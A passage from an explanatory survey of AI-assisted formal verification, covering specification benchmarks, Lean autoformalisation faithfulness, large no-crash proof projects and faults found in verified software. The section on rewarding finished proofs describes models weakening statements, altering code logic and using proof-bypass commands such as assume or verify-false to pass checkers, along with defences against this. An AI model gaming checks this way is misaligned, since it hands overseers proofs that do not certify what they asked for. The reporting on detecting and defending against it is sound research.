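2. They collect wrong outputs. A language model writes plausible but flawed versions of the program, and a tool makes small mechanical changes to the code. If these produce too few wrong outputs, the pipeline alters right ones directly. It aims for ten wrong outputs for each right one.
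3. A tool called Post2Exe turns the postcondition into a program that returns true or false. A formula such as "for every position *i* in the list, the element is at most *r*" becomes a loop that looks at each position and returns false if it finds a larger element.
4. They run this program on each pair of input and output. If it returns false for a right output, the postcondition is too strict. If it returns true for a wrong one, the postcondition is too loose.

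This test does not use the model's code, so the result concerns only the specification. For the list [5, 3, 7], the postcondition "at least zero" correctly returns true for 7 but also returns true for 0, so it is too loose.

Xie and colleagues first used the method on their own reference specifications. A coding agent had drafted most of these and human experts had reviewed them, but the tests exposed 60 postconditions that were too loose. One was for a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition didn't require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8]. The experts had been looking for this kind of omission, in formulas typically about 26 lines long, and still missed some.

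The models did far worse at writing specifications than at writing programs. Each model had one attempt, and its precondition also had to be equivalent to the reference.

| Model | Correct programs | Correct specifications |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.1% | 12.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 0.4% |

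Some of the failed specifications would not mislead anybody, because Verus cannot read them and so nobody can prove anything with them. Xie and colleagues suggest that models are much less familiar with formal specifications than with ordinary code.

Post2Exe could translate only 85% of the benchmark's postconditions, and people had to review the rest, including those that range over unlimited sets of values. The method is also harder to apply when a problem has several right answers, since an altered output may be right too. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), the benchmark's repository holds 61 more problems that lack test suites and whose outputs need a problem-specific judge.

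### Which faults models make, and which ones judges miss

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) takes its hardest tests from Codeforces competitors, who can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input designed to break it. A good precondition should reject any input that the site rejects as invalid. If the input is valid and the rival's program answers wrongly, a good postcondition should reject that answer. The team collected these cases and the site's official tests for 581 problems.

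Their simplest illustration is a search for the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, with −1 as the answer if the number is absent. It shows four ways in which a specification can go wrong:

| Fault in the specification | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires each element to be larger than the last | It rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
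| The precondition doesn't require the list to be sorted | It accepts the invalid list 3, 2, 3 |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | It rejects the right answer when 24 is absent |
| The postcondition allows any position that holds the number | It accepts position 3 for 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

These faults have different consequences. The first leaves some of the user's inputs outside the proof, and the fourth lets a wrong program pass, so both undermine the conditions that carry a theorem over to what the user wants. The second and third are more likely to block a proof of a correct program, which somebody will notice. (Readers who turn to the papers should know that Xie and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues use the words "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses.)

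The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, and three open models for between 21.5% and 25.5%. Gemini's score is far above its 22.6% on VeriContest, but the two benchmarks differ in their problems, scoring and conditions. In Verus-SpecGym, the model could run the verifier, read the errors and revise its work for up to 75 minutes.

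GPT-5.3-Codex scored 57.8%, but it would have scored 76.6% without the tests of what a specification should reject. About a quarter of its specifications that accepted every correct case also accepted at least one incorrect case. The model had usually understood the problems whose specifications it got wrong. Agarwal and colleagues had programs from the same model for 187 of these problems, and it had solved 153 of them in Python.

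They also tried a language model as the judge. GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that had compiled but failed at least one test, and it approved 49 (25.7%). Because the same model wrote and judged the specifications, it may have repeated the same misreading.

### Comparing one specification with another

Tests cover only a sample of inputs and outputs. Where a trusted reference exists, a verifier can compare two specifications on all of them. Let P and Q be the precondition and postcondition that a model wrote, and P₀ and Q₀ those of the reference. The two specifications are equivalent if all four of these implications hold:

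> P₀ ⇒ P, P ⇒ P₀, Q ⇒ Q₀, Q₀ ⇒ Q

If the first fails, the model's version excludes an input that it should cover. If the third fails, the model's version allows a result that the reference forbids. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that returns a shortest list from a collection. The model's contract required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it allowed the answer [9].

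Wang and colleagues generated 13,716 Verus files and checked three things about each: whether the contract was trivial, whether it distinguished correct outputs from incorrect ones in tests, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to the reference. Only 42.3% of the files that Verus accepted passed all three checks. The tests rejected 23.6% of the accepted files, and of those that passed the tests, Verus could prove 63.2% equivalent to their references.

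The true share of faithful contracts may be higher than 42.3%, because a failed proof attempt doesn't show that two contracts differ. The reference contracts can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of their 762 for review and found likely defects in 36. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 model-written files that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version.

*DafnyCert* (2026) describes a check that needs no reference. It tries to prove that a specification allows at most one output for each input. The requirement that the output be "at least zero" would fail, because it allows both 0 and 7 for the list [5, 3, 7]. But the check cannot show that the one permitted output is the right one. The contract for whole-number division would pass, although it gives 3 for 17 divided by 5, and a shop packing 17 items into boxes of five needs 4 boxes.

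### The same fault in mathematics

Researchers have studied the same problem in mathematics, where a model translates a theorem from English into Lean. The results are about mathematical statements, not code, but the task resembles writing a specification because Lean can check a proof of the theorem the model wrote but not whether that theorem matches the English.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested this on 227 statements from university textbooks. Their GPT-5.2 agent could search Lean's library and read the compiler's error messages. It produced valid Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two language models judged the translation faithful for only 57.7% of the 227. Three people then examined the 67 rejected translations, and a majority of them confirmed 54 as real errors, which accounts for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures.

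One of the agent's translations was of a textbook statement that a non-empty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The Lean version looks like a word-for-word translation, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse to be the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every assumption but does not contain the identity. The reviewers gave this translation scores of 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Someone who knows the mathematics but not the library's convention can approve such a statement by mistake.

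Newer models do much better. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced valid Lean for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2 as judge accepted 83.3% for each. A further review by two language models classed only 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors and attributed most of the others to the judge. That review misses about one error in six, Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Nobody audited the translations that the judge accepted. Still, the improvement over GPT-5.2, which scored about 21% under the same conditions, is too large for these problems to explain.

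As models improve, a larger share of an automated judge's rejections are mistaken. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful statements and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 statements are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of them along with 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them along with 99 faithful ones, so only 8% of its rejections are correct. A person checking those rejections would spend nearly all their time on faithful statements.

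The impossible assumption 3ˣ = 5, described earlier, comes from a second mathematical study, *FaithformBench*, by Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026). They took 12,784 correct steps from worked solutions and had a language model change each one slightly to make it false. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if an automatic prover can prove the translation, the translator has changed the claim. In the 3ˣ = 5 case, a specialised translator called Kimina rightly treated x as a real number in the original step but made it a natural number in the false version.

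All four specialised translators in the study often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, did this most often on the three harder problem sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did so much less often.

### Why rewarding finished proofs can weaken the statement

Suppose training gives a model one point whenever the checker accepts a theorem and proof that the model wrote. If statement A implies statement B, any proof of A can serve as the first part of a proof of B, so weakening a statement generally makes it easier to prove. For instance, the full contract for division implies that the result is at least zero. If a hypothetical model succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts with the full contract and 95 of 100 with the weak one, it would earn more than twice as many points from the weak one. Training makes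 whatever earned points more likely, so weak statements become more common even if the model has no intention to cheat. The pressure is greater when the original claim is false, because no faithful translation of it has a proof and every point must come from an unfaithful one.

Cornish and colleagues think their specialised translators' habit is a likely side effect of this kind of training. The comparison with general-purpose models fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the general-purpose models are also much larger. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which concerns code, likewise warns that a program may pass the verifier because its specification is too weak.

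Repeated attempts against a checker can have a similar effect without any training. When Zhang and colleagues let their agent see Lean's error messages, with no other tools, the number of valid translations rose from 54 to 203. The judges accepted 127 of these as faithful, up from 45. Unfaithful translations rose from 9 to 76, which was nearly half of the total gain. Error messages help the model produce something Lean will accept, and it can do that by changing the meaning.

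The AxDafny system has several defences against this. It starts from a specification that the model must not change, and then:

- it compares the `requires` and `ensures` clauses before and after, and rejects a file that has lost any of the originals;
- it searches for commands that bypass proof, such as `assume`, which makes Dafny take a fact for granted, and `{:verify false}`, which turns verification off;
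- it runs Dafny on what remains;
- it asks another language model to look for tricks that the fixed rules miss, such as redefining a predicate so that it is always true.

A specification that adds a precondition to the originals, such as the condition *a* < *b* that made the division function useless, would pass the first check as Breen and colleagues describe it. Their benchmark separately requires that the given specification stay unmodified, which should catch the addition.

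A model can also keep the specification but change the program. *DafnyPro* (2026) describes models that were supposed only to add proof hints to existing code but altered its logic while rewriting the file, for example by giving a variable a different starting value. To catch this, it strips out the hints and checks that the remaining code is identical to the original. All these defences compare the model's work with something fixed in advance. When the model writes the specification itself, there is no original to compare it with, so the person who made the request has to supply the standard.

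### Formal models of real systems

*SysMoBench* (2025) sets a task closer to industrial practice than competition problems, which are small and come with full descriptions. A language model receives the source code of a real system and must write a formal model of it in TLA⁺, a language that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use to check the designs of distributed systems. The eleven systems range from simple locks, which stop two parts of a program from using the same data at once, to databases spread over many servers.

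SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA* reports that leading language models scored near 100% on syntax, but averaged about 46% on whether their formal models matched the code and 41% on whether those formal models satisfied the properties the system should have. To measure the match, the benchmark records the real system as it runs and splits the record into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. A checker then determines whether the formal model allows each step.

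Only a comparison like this can expose a formal model such as the one of Etcd, described earlier, which Claude had in effect copied from a research paper. Claude Sonnet's formal model of ZooKeeper had two opposite errors. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes, and the model kept out-of-date votes, so it could reach states that the real system never reaches. The model also rejected messages from later election rounds. When a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the real code moves the server to round 2 and then handles the message. Because the model rejected the message, it never reached states that the real system enters in every election.

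Missing states are more dangerous for a proof than extra ones. Extra states usually lead to false alarms, which somebody will investigate. A proof that nothing bad can happen does not cover missing states, so a fault there can go unnoticed.

These scores are already out of date for the best tools. The same team has built Specula, an agent that reads the code and writes the formal model in stages, and it gets full marks for conformance and properties on the current tasks. A model with full marks could still contain errors, because the test covers only what the system did in the recorded runs. In one run, the system never used one of its lock operations, so the team had no recorded steps to test that part of the model against.

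### From short tasks to large programs

Most of the code benchmarks measure how well a model translates a requirement that someone has already written out in full. A competition problem states the permitted inputs, the required output and usually some examples, and many competitors have looked for gaps in it. The developer at the shop wrote only one sentence. A model could score 100% on VeriContest and still write a specification that omits the staff's expectation that same-day orders stay in the sequence they arrived.

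The selection also favored problems that suited the tools. Xie and colleagues left out tasks that needed decimal arithmetic or complex data structures, and dropped any that neither the agent nor an expert could verify in about 40 minutes. Most of the remaining problems are single functions that take an input and return an output. They keep no records between calls, send nothing over a network and share no data with other programs, so a specification loses no marks for leaving out such behavior.

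Proofs can expose faulty contracts inside a large program, because the contracts have to fit together. If a function's postcondition is too weak, the proof of another function that relies on it will usually fail. If a function's precondition is too narrow, its callers may be unable to meet it. The risk inside the program is therefore lower than it would be if errors were independent. In that case, if 95% of contracts were faithful, a program with 100 functions would have a fully faithful set less than 1% of the time. Faults are more likely to survive in the theorem about the whole program and in the assumptions about its users, files, network and hardware, because no further proof depends on getting these right. Agarwal and colleagues note that specifications for whole repositories may expose weaknesses that their single-file tasks do not.

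## Large projects that proved properties of real software

In 2025, AI-written proofs still mostly concerned small programs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 12,504 formal specifications, most of them for a single function, and required them to write both the program and the proof. The models usually had five attempts and saw the proof checker's error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Success at the narrower task of proving existing Dafny code had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. The researchers also inspected a random sample of translated specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could meet, so a few of the successes may mean little.

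By late 2026, AI systems were proving properties of whole compiled programs that people already used. In October, Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that verification no longer needs years of expert effort. Both companies benefit if readers believe this, and the press coverage mostly repeats Anthropic's own figures.

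### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The libraries are all in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. To include a library, somebody writes a fuzz test, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some part of the library, such as the routine that opens an image. The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly with different bytes and records any crash.

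Whoever wrote the fuzz test expected that no input would make the program crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned that expectation into a theorem for each of 239 fuzz tests, or entry points, about two per library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the conditions, which amount to this:

> for every input x smaller than 64 MB, the compiled program, run on x in the modelled machine, exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion

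A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory the program has set aside for it, and attackers can often exploit such an error to take control of the program. An assertion is a check that a programmer writes into the code to stop the program if a condition is false.

The method has four steps:

1. A compiler turns the fuzz test and the library into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors.
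2. The fuzz test's expected outcome becomes a Rocq theorem about that program. This conversion is automatic.
3. Claude writes a proof.
4. Rocq's kernel accepts or rejects it.

In the second step, Claude doesn't choose the theorem, so it can't make the work easier by weakening the statement, one of the dangers described earlier.

The first step shrinks the trusted base because the theorem is about the instructions that the processor runs. Most verification projects prove something about source code and then trust a compiler to translate it. Here, a harmful compiler mistake would make the proof fail, and so would a harmful fault in the language's runtime. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime underneath a verified zlib.

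Proofs about machine code are very long, and much of their length comes from working at such a low level. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the project produced about 180 million lines of proof. A Russian-language report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

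Anthropic says the work took a few weeks. For comparison, category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof about one rule of a blockchain, that every transaction the network accepts will be able to pay at least its fees when it runs. That proof took four person-weeks in July 2025 and covered a formal model of the rule, not the compiled program. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

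### When a proof gets stuck

Suppose a library copies a name from an input file into a 256-byte buffer. To prove that the copy is safe, Claude has to show that the name is never longer than 256 bytes. If the code checks the length first, the proof can use that check. If it doesn't, no proof exists, and looking at why the attempt got stuck leads to an input that breaks the program, such as a file containing a 257-byte name. An attempt can also get stuck on correct code, but an input that makes the program fail shows that the code has a bug.

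Claude then patches the bug, and the proof continues on the patched program. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The project also found logic errors. OSS-Fuzz had already tested these libraries heavily, so the bugs are good evidence that proof can reveal faults random inputs miss.

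An AI can find bugs by formalising code, without finishing a proof or even choosing a theorem in advance. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of proposed changes that fixed bugs, including some that arose only when operations happened in an unlucky order. They point out that such a run doesn't establish whether the code is correct. A completed proof for an entry point answers a narrow question about the code.

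Patches need to be reviewed by someone who knows what the library is for. A program that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy all 239 theorems. The libraries in OSS-Fuzz were not such programs, because they already had users and tests before anyone tried to prove anything about them. But a patch is new code, and the easiest way to stop a crash on an awkward file may be to reject the file. If the library should have been able to open that file, the patched version satisfies the theorem but still doesn't work correctly.

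A proof about a patched program also doesn't protect anyone still running the unpatched version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for entry points that needed no changes, the specifications for entry points it could not prove, and some trusted components that had not been public. Outsiders can check the published proofs by running Rocq, so they don't have to take either company's word for them. The figure of 239 counts only successes, so it is not a success rate.

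### What the no-crash theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns a single-threaded program, which does one thing at a time. Many real programs run several threads at once, and two threads that change the same record at the same moment can corrupt it. The program is also static, meaning that all the library code it needs is in one file. Programs on Linux commonly load shared libraries when they start, and the version on a user's computer may differ from the one in the proof.

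The proof includes Linux only as a formal model. If the real system responds to a request in a way that the model does not allow, the proof does not cover what happens next. The model also gives the program a fixed amount of memory. A request for memory that succeeds under one budget can fail under another, and programmers often neglect the code that handles the failure. OpenNET also lists misbehaving hardware as a risk that the proof does not cover.

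A proof about a program compiled for RISC-V is a guarantee only for that compiled program. Most laptops and servers use x86 or ARM chips, and compiling the same source code for them produces different instructions. The proof is still strong evidence about the source, because a mistake there will often show up on every processor.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published proof about a complete Linux process running an x86 program, including the standard C library built into it. Leip explains that x86 instructions are notably harder to model than RISC-V instructions but much more common in practice.

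The largest omission is whether the output is correct. In the notation used earlier, S(x) contains every run that ends normally, whatever answer the program gives. For the shop's division function, a theorem of this kind would rule out a crash when the box size is zero, but it would allow 3, 4 or 900 as the number of boxes for 17 items. The theorem covers the answer only where the fuzz test contains an assertion about it. For example, if a test compresses some data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the theorem covers that assertion too.

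### Proving that the output is right

The same project includes two proofs of functional correctness, which means that the program gives the right result as well as avoiding crashes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for zlib's data format.

The standard's checksum shows how much more this requires. Compressed data ends with this number, which the program computes from the original bytes to detect damage later. The program keeps two running totals, both of which wrap round at 65,521. The first starts at 1 and adds each byte. The second starts at 0 and, after each byte, adds the current value of the first. For the bytes 3, 1 and 2, the first total goes to 4, 5 and 7, and the second to 4, 9 and 16. The checksum is 16 × 65,536 + 7 = 1,048,583. If a programmer started the first total at 0, the result would be 851,974. The program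 would never crash, but it would reject good files as damaged.

| Fault in a decompression program | Proof that it never crashes | Proof that it follows the standard |
|---|---|---|
| It writes one byte past the end of its memory | Fails | Fails |
| It starts the checksum at 0 instead of 1 | Succeeds | Fails |
| It lets a small file expand to a thousand times its size and fill the user's disk | Can succeed | Can succeed |

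To find the last fault, a reviewer has to think about where the files come from, because the standard describes a data format and doesn't specify how much output a particular application should accept.

Functional proofs are harder to produce in bulk because each program needs its own specification. "Does not crash" means much the same for an image library as for an XML library, but the correct output differs. For zlib, written requirements at least existed, but they had to be translated from English into a formal language.

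For the second functional proof, Claude used Rust to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for a subset of Python. Verus checked the proof that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behavior. Python offers less to base such a description on, because its reference manual is in ordinary prose and in practice people treat CPython, the standard interpreter, as the authority on details. The description therefore had to agree with CPython, a large program with no formal specification of its own.

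In whole-number division, Python rounds −7 divided by 2 down to −4, while Rust rounds it towards zero to −3. A model trained on more Rust than Python might have written Rust's rule into the formal description of Python. The proof would still succeed because the interpreter would match the description, but Python programs that divide negative numbers could give wrong answers.

Testing can catch this. The project generated more than 1.7 million random Python programs and ran each on both CPython and the new interpreter. Because the interpreter provably follows the description, any disagreement points to the description or to something the proof relies on. The results matched in 99.95% of cases. According to OpenNET, the remaining 0.05%, about 850 programs, were known edge cases.

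The strength of this evidence depends on the random programs. If the two interpreters disagreed on two in every million programs of the kind the generator writes, apart from the known cases, 1.7 million runs would have a 97% chance of exposing at least one disagreement. But the programs people write differ from randomly generated ones, and the runs don't test any feature that the generator never uses.

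Fuzzing can also test the trusted base. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified proof checker in the Linux kernel that decides whether a user's small program is safe to load there. Its developers fed about 64 million deliberately altered proofs to Keel and to an older, unverified checker. Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the fuzzing exposed five of the numbered bugs in the older checker, two of which no other method had found. The developers write that fuzzing adds nothing to a proof but does test its assumptions, in this case that a real compiler and real memory behave as the formal model says. They also read by hand every step that the older checker accepted and Keel rejected, because each was either a bug in the older checker or a valid step missing from Keel's specification.

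### Security properties of a messaging library

Some of the strongest guarantees so far concern Signal, the encrypted messaging service. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents proved properties of libsignal, the library that carries out Signal's encryption. The proofs apply to libsignal's unmodified code, compiled for the 64-bit ARM processors found in most phones. The proven properties include forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (after such a theft, the conversation can become secret again).

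These properties are much closer to what a user wants than the absence of crashes, but they need much longer formal specifications. People guided an agent in writing the specifications, and other agents then produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof without supervision. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, and Lean's kernel can't check whether those lines describe the right things. A human reviewer therefore has one line to read for every 250 lines of proof. That is still 650 pages at 40 lines a page, and a mistake in them could undermine a theorem that the kernel has accepted.

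### One specification for many programs

Reusing a specification can reduce this reading. The no-crash project already applies one rule for turning fuzz tests into theorems to all 239 entry points. Someone who has checked that rule and the models of the processor and Linux doesn't need to check them again for the next library, but still needs to see which parts of the library the fuzz test reaches.

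Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library written by language models. Its developers wrote a Lean specification for each algorithm and a formal model of each of six processor instruction sets. For each combination of algorithm and instruction set, a language model wrote assembly code, which is close to raw machine instructions, and a proof that the code computes what the specification requires. The proofs also show that the code is constant-time, so its running time doesn't leak the secret key. A library like this with 50 algorithms would contain 300 programs, but a reviewer would have to read only the 50 specifications and six processor models. This saves the most review effort when code, like this library's, is so aggressively optimised that people find it hard to read.

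Theorem's *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, makes the general argument for this approach. It notes that reviewing AI-written code takes human effort in proportion to the amount of code. It proposes that people instead review a specification generator, a program that produces the specification for any task of a given type. They review the generator once, however many tasks it is used for.

The demonstration translated 1,276 statements from *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from Rocq into Lean. For each statement, the generator read the Rocq source and produced a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy. An AI agent wrote the Lean version. A tool converted that version back into Rocq so that both versions were in the same language, and the agent then had to prove them equivalent.

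"Equivalent" had to be defined carefully. Two data types are usually considered equivalent if each value of either type can be converted to the other and back without losing anything, as with "true or false" and "yes or no". But under this definition, any two true logical statements are equivalent. Theorem points out that "True" would then count as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" if the compiler was correct. The generator therefore requires a statement and its translation to correspond part by part.

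The grader also has to block vacuous proofs. If the source merely assumes that the real numbers exist, a model could define them in Lean as an empty set while keeping the assumption that they are not empty. Anything follows from that contradiction, including every equivalence the model has to prove. An error in the generator or the grader could affect all 1,276 translations at once, so these are the parts to review most carefully.

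AI agents translated and proved 1,237 of the statements (97%) without help. Six very hard statements held up the other 33. A person solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed about 2.75 years of work to do it all by hand. That comparison overstates the time saved, since the 15 hours do not include building the generator. The textbook was probably in the models' training data, although the proofs of equivalence were new. Theorem also acknowledges that textbook exercises are not real-world software engineering.

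The argument works for tasks in which an existing program already shows what the new one should do. Theorem names translation between languages, optimisation, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and parallelisation (splitting work so that parts of it run at the same time). In each case the generic specification is that the new program gives the same result as the old one on every input:

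> for every x, new(x) = old(x)

The specification is short even for a very large program, because nobody has to describe what the program does. The drawback, as with de Moura's slow reference programs, is that the new program must reproduce the old one's behaviour, including its mistakes. If the shop's old software puts order 10 before order 9, the proof would fail for a translation that corrected this.

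New code can also give the same results as the old code without achieving the purpose of the change. People optimise code to make it faster, which can be measured by running it. They refactor code to make it easier to read and change, but a tangled new version can give the same results as a tidy old one, so a reader still has to judge whether the refactoring was an improvement.

Theorem suggests that, as programs grow, much new work consists of transforming existing features. This is only partly convincing. Suppose a shop adds discount codes to its checkout. A generic specification can require that an order without a code costs the same as before, and a proof of that would be useful. But the specification can't determine whether a customer may combine two codes, or whether the discount applies to delivery. Somebody at the shop has to decide, and then check that the new specification records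 the decision correctly.

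## Reports of faults in software that had been proved correct

People have found faults in several programs that had been proved correct. A correctness theorem guarantees that a program does what the user wants only if every actual input meets the precondition, every result the specification allows is acceptable to the user, and the running program behaves like the formal model. In most of the cases below, one of these conditions failed. In a few, the proof checker accepted a false theorem.

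### What the lean-zip theorems cover

The AI-written version of zlib that de Moura described is called lean-zip. Kim Morrison, a developer of Lean, ran the project. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 sessions with Claude between February and April 2026. The central theorem, in ordinary notation, is:

> for all data d smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level k, decompress(compress(d, k)) = d

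The project also proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for raw DEFLATE, the compression method inside zlib files, and for gzip, another file format that uses it. When de Moura wrote, work had begun on a faster version and a proof that it matches the first.

A library that returns its input unchanged satisfies the central theorem. So does one that "compresses" by adding 1 to every byte, with 255 becoming 0, and "decompresses" by subtracting 1. Neither library makes files smaller, and no other program could open the files. The DEFLATE and gzip theorems have the same gap because they too state only that the library's decompressor reverses its own compressor. Anyone reading the code would immediately notice either problem.

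The theorem also does not cover files that lean-zip's own compressor did not produce. Decompression programs often have to process such files, some of which are damaged or malicious.

In a March talk, de Moura (2026, in *Lean*) summed up the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The theorem still had its one-gigabyte limit at the time. By June, Lean (2026) was presenting a version in which the caller sets a maximum output size and the round trip works for any data within that limit. Callers can also use the limit to guard against "zip bombs", small files that expand until they exhaust memory or disk space.

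### Fuzzing lean-zip

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan, who writes the blog kirancodes.me, had a Claude agent attack lean-zip over a weekend. Gopinathan first removed the theorems, the documentation and the optional links to the original C library, because Claude might give up early if it learned that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the library, including the routines that open ZIP, gzip and tar files. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. Other tools checked for memory errors.

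The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times without exposing any memory errors in the application code compiled from Lean. If these runs had been independent random samples, the rate of such errors would be below about 3 in 100 million, with 95% confidence. But fuzzers mostly vary inputs they have already tried, and attackers don't choose files at random, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of how thoroughly Claude searched.

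The round-trip theorem didn't contribute much to this result because it doesn't cover malformed files. The language probably contributed more, since ordinary Lean code needs either a proof or a run-time check that each array position it uses exists. This prevents many of the memory errors that occur in C programs.

Claude did find two faults elsewhere. The first was in the code that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of each file inside it, and lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking the figure against the archive's size. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) therefore crashed the program. Nobody had proved anything about this module, so the first condition failed, because people would open archives that no theorem covered.

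A reviewer could plausibly have caught this, because security reviewers know to be suspicious when a program uses an unchecked number from an untrusted file to decide how much memory to request. The standard `unzip` program makes the missing comparison.

The second fault was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, with the extra 24 for its own records. Sizes on a 64-bit machine wrap round at 2⁶⁴, so for *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum is 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and could then write far more than that into them. In the formal model, arrays always have room for their contents. The real ones did not, so the third condition failed in one of the ways Hoare described in 1969. When Gopinathan wrote about the fault, it was in every version of Lean 4 released by then, and a fix was pending.

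A reviewer of lean-zip would have had little reason to read the runtime's source code. A reviewer of the runtime could have noticed the one-line unchecked addition, but it had remained in every release. The two faults were connected because the archive code passed on the size claimed in a ZIP header without checking it, so a header that claimed the largest possible size triggered the overflow. A reviewer who insisted on checking the size would have blocked this route to the overflow too, without knowing that the runtime had a fault.

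One objection to Gopinathan's headline, "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug", is that the proved part was correct. The faults were in the runtime and the archive reader, and fixing them would not change the theorem or its proof. Gopinathan agrees in the article that both faults were outside what the proofs cover, and calls the clean result for the application code the remarkable finding.

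The remaining criticism concerns how people describe verified software. Users run the whole program, so an archive that crashes it is a nuisance whichever module has the fault. Someone who hears "for every possible input" will reasonably assume that this includes ZIP files. To prevent that misunderstanding, the announcement would have had to name the functions that had been proved correct, the size limit and the underlying runtime.

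### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

lean-zip's theorem was still true despite the runtime fault. A fault in the proof checker can be worse, because the checker may accept a false theorem. If it accepts even one contradiction, any statement can be proved. For example, if a checker accepts 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by 897 gives 0 = 897, and adding 3 gives 3 = 900. If a division function wrongly returns 900 for 17 items in boxes of 5, it can then be proved to return the correct answer, 3.

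Lean's kernel accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and published by Ramana Kumar on July 25, 2026. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Three days later, Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after that, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released the fix the same day in version 4.32.2.

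The fault was a missing check in Lean's kernel. Lean users can define new kinds of data, and a definition can have parameters, as "list of numbers" has the parameter "numbers". In certain nested definitions, the kernel discarded unused parameters without checking that the expressions supplied for them were valid. Lean's normal front end does check these expressions, so a proof could reach the fault only through a metaprogram, which is code that runs during compilation and can pass definitions directly to the kernel. The postmortem describes the fault as a mistake in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying logic.

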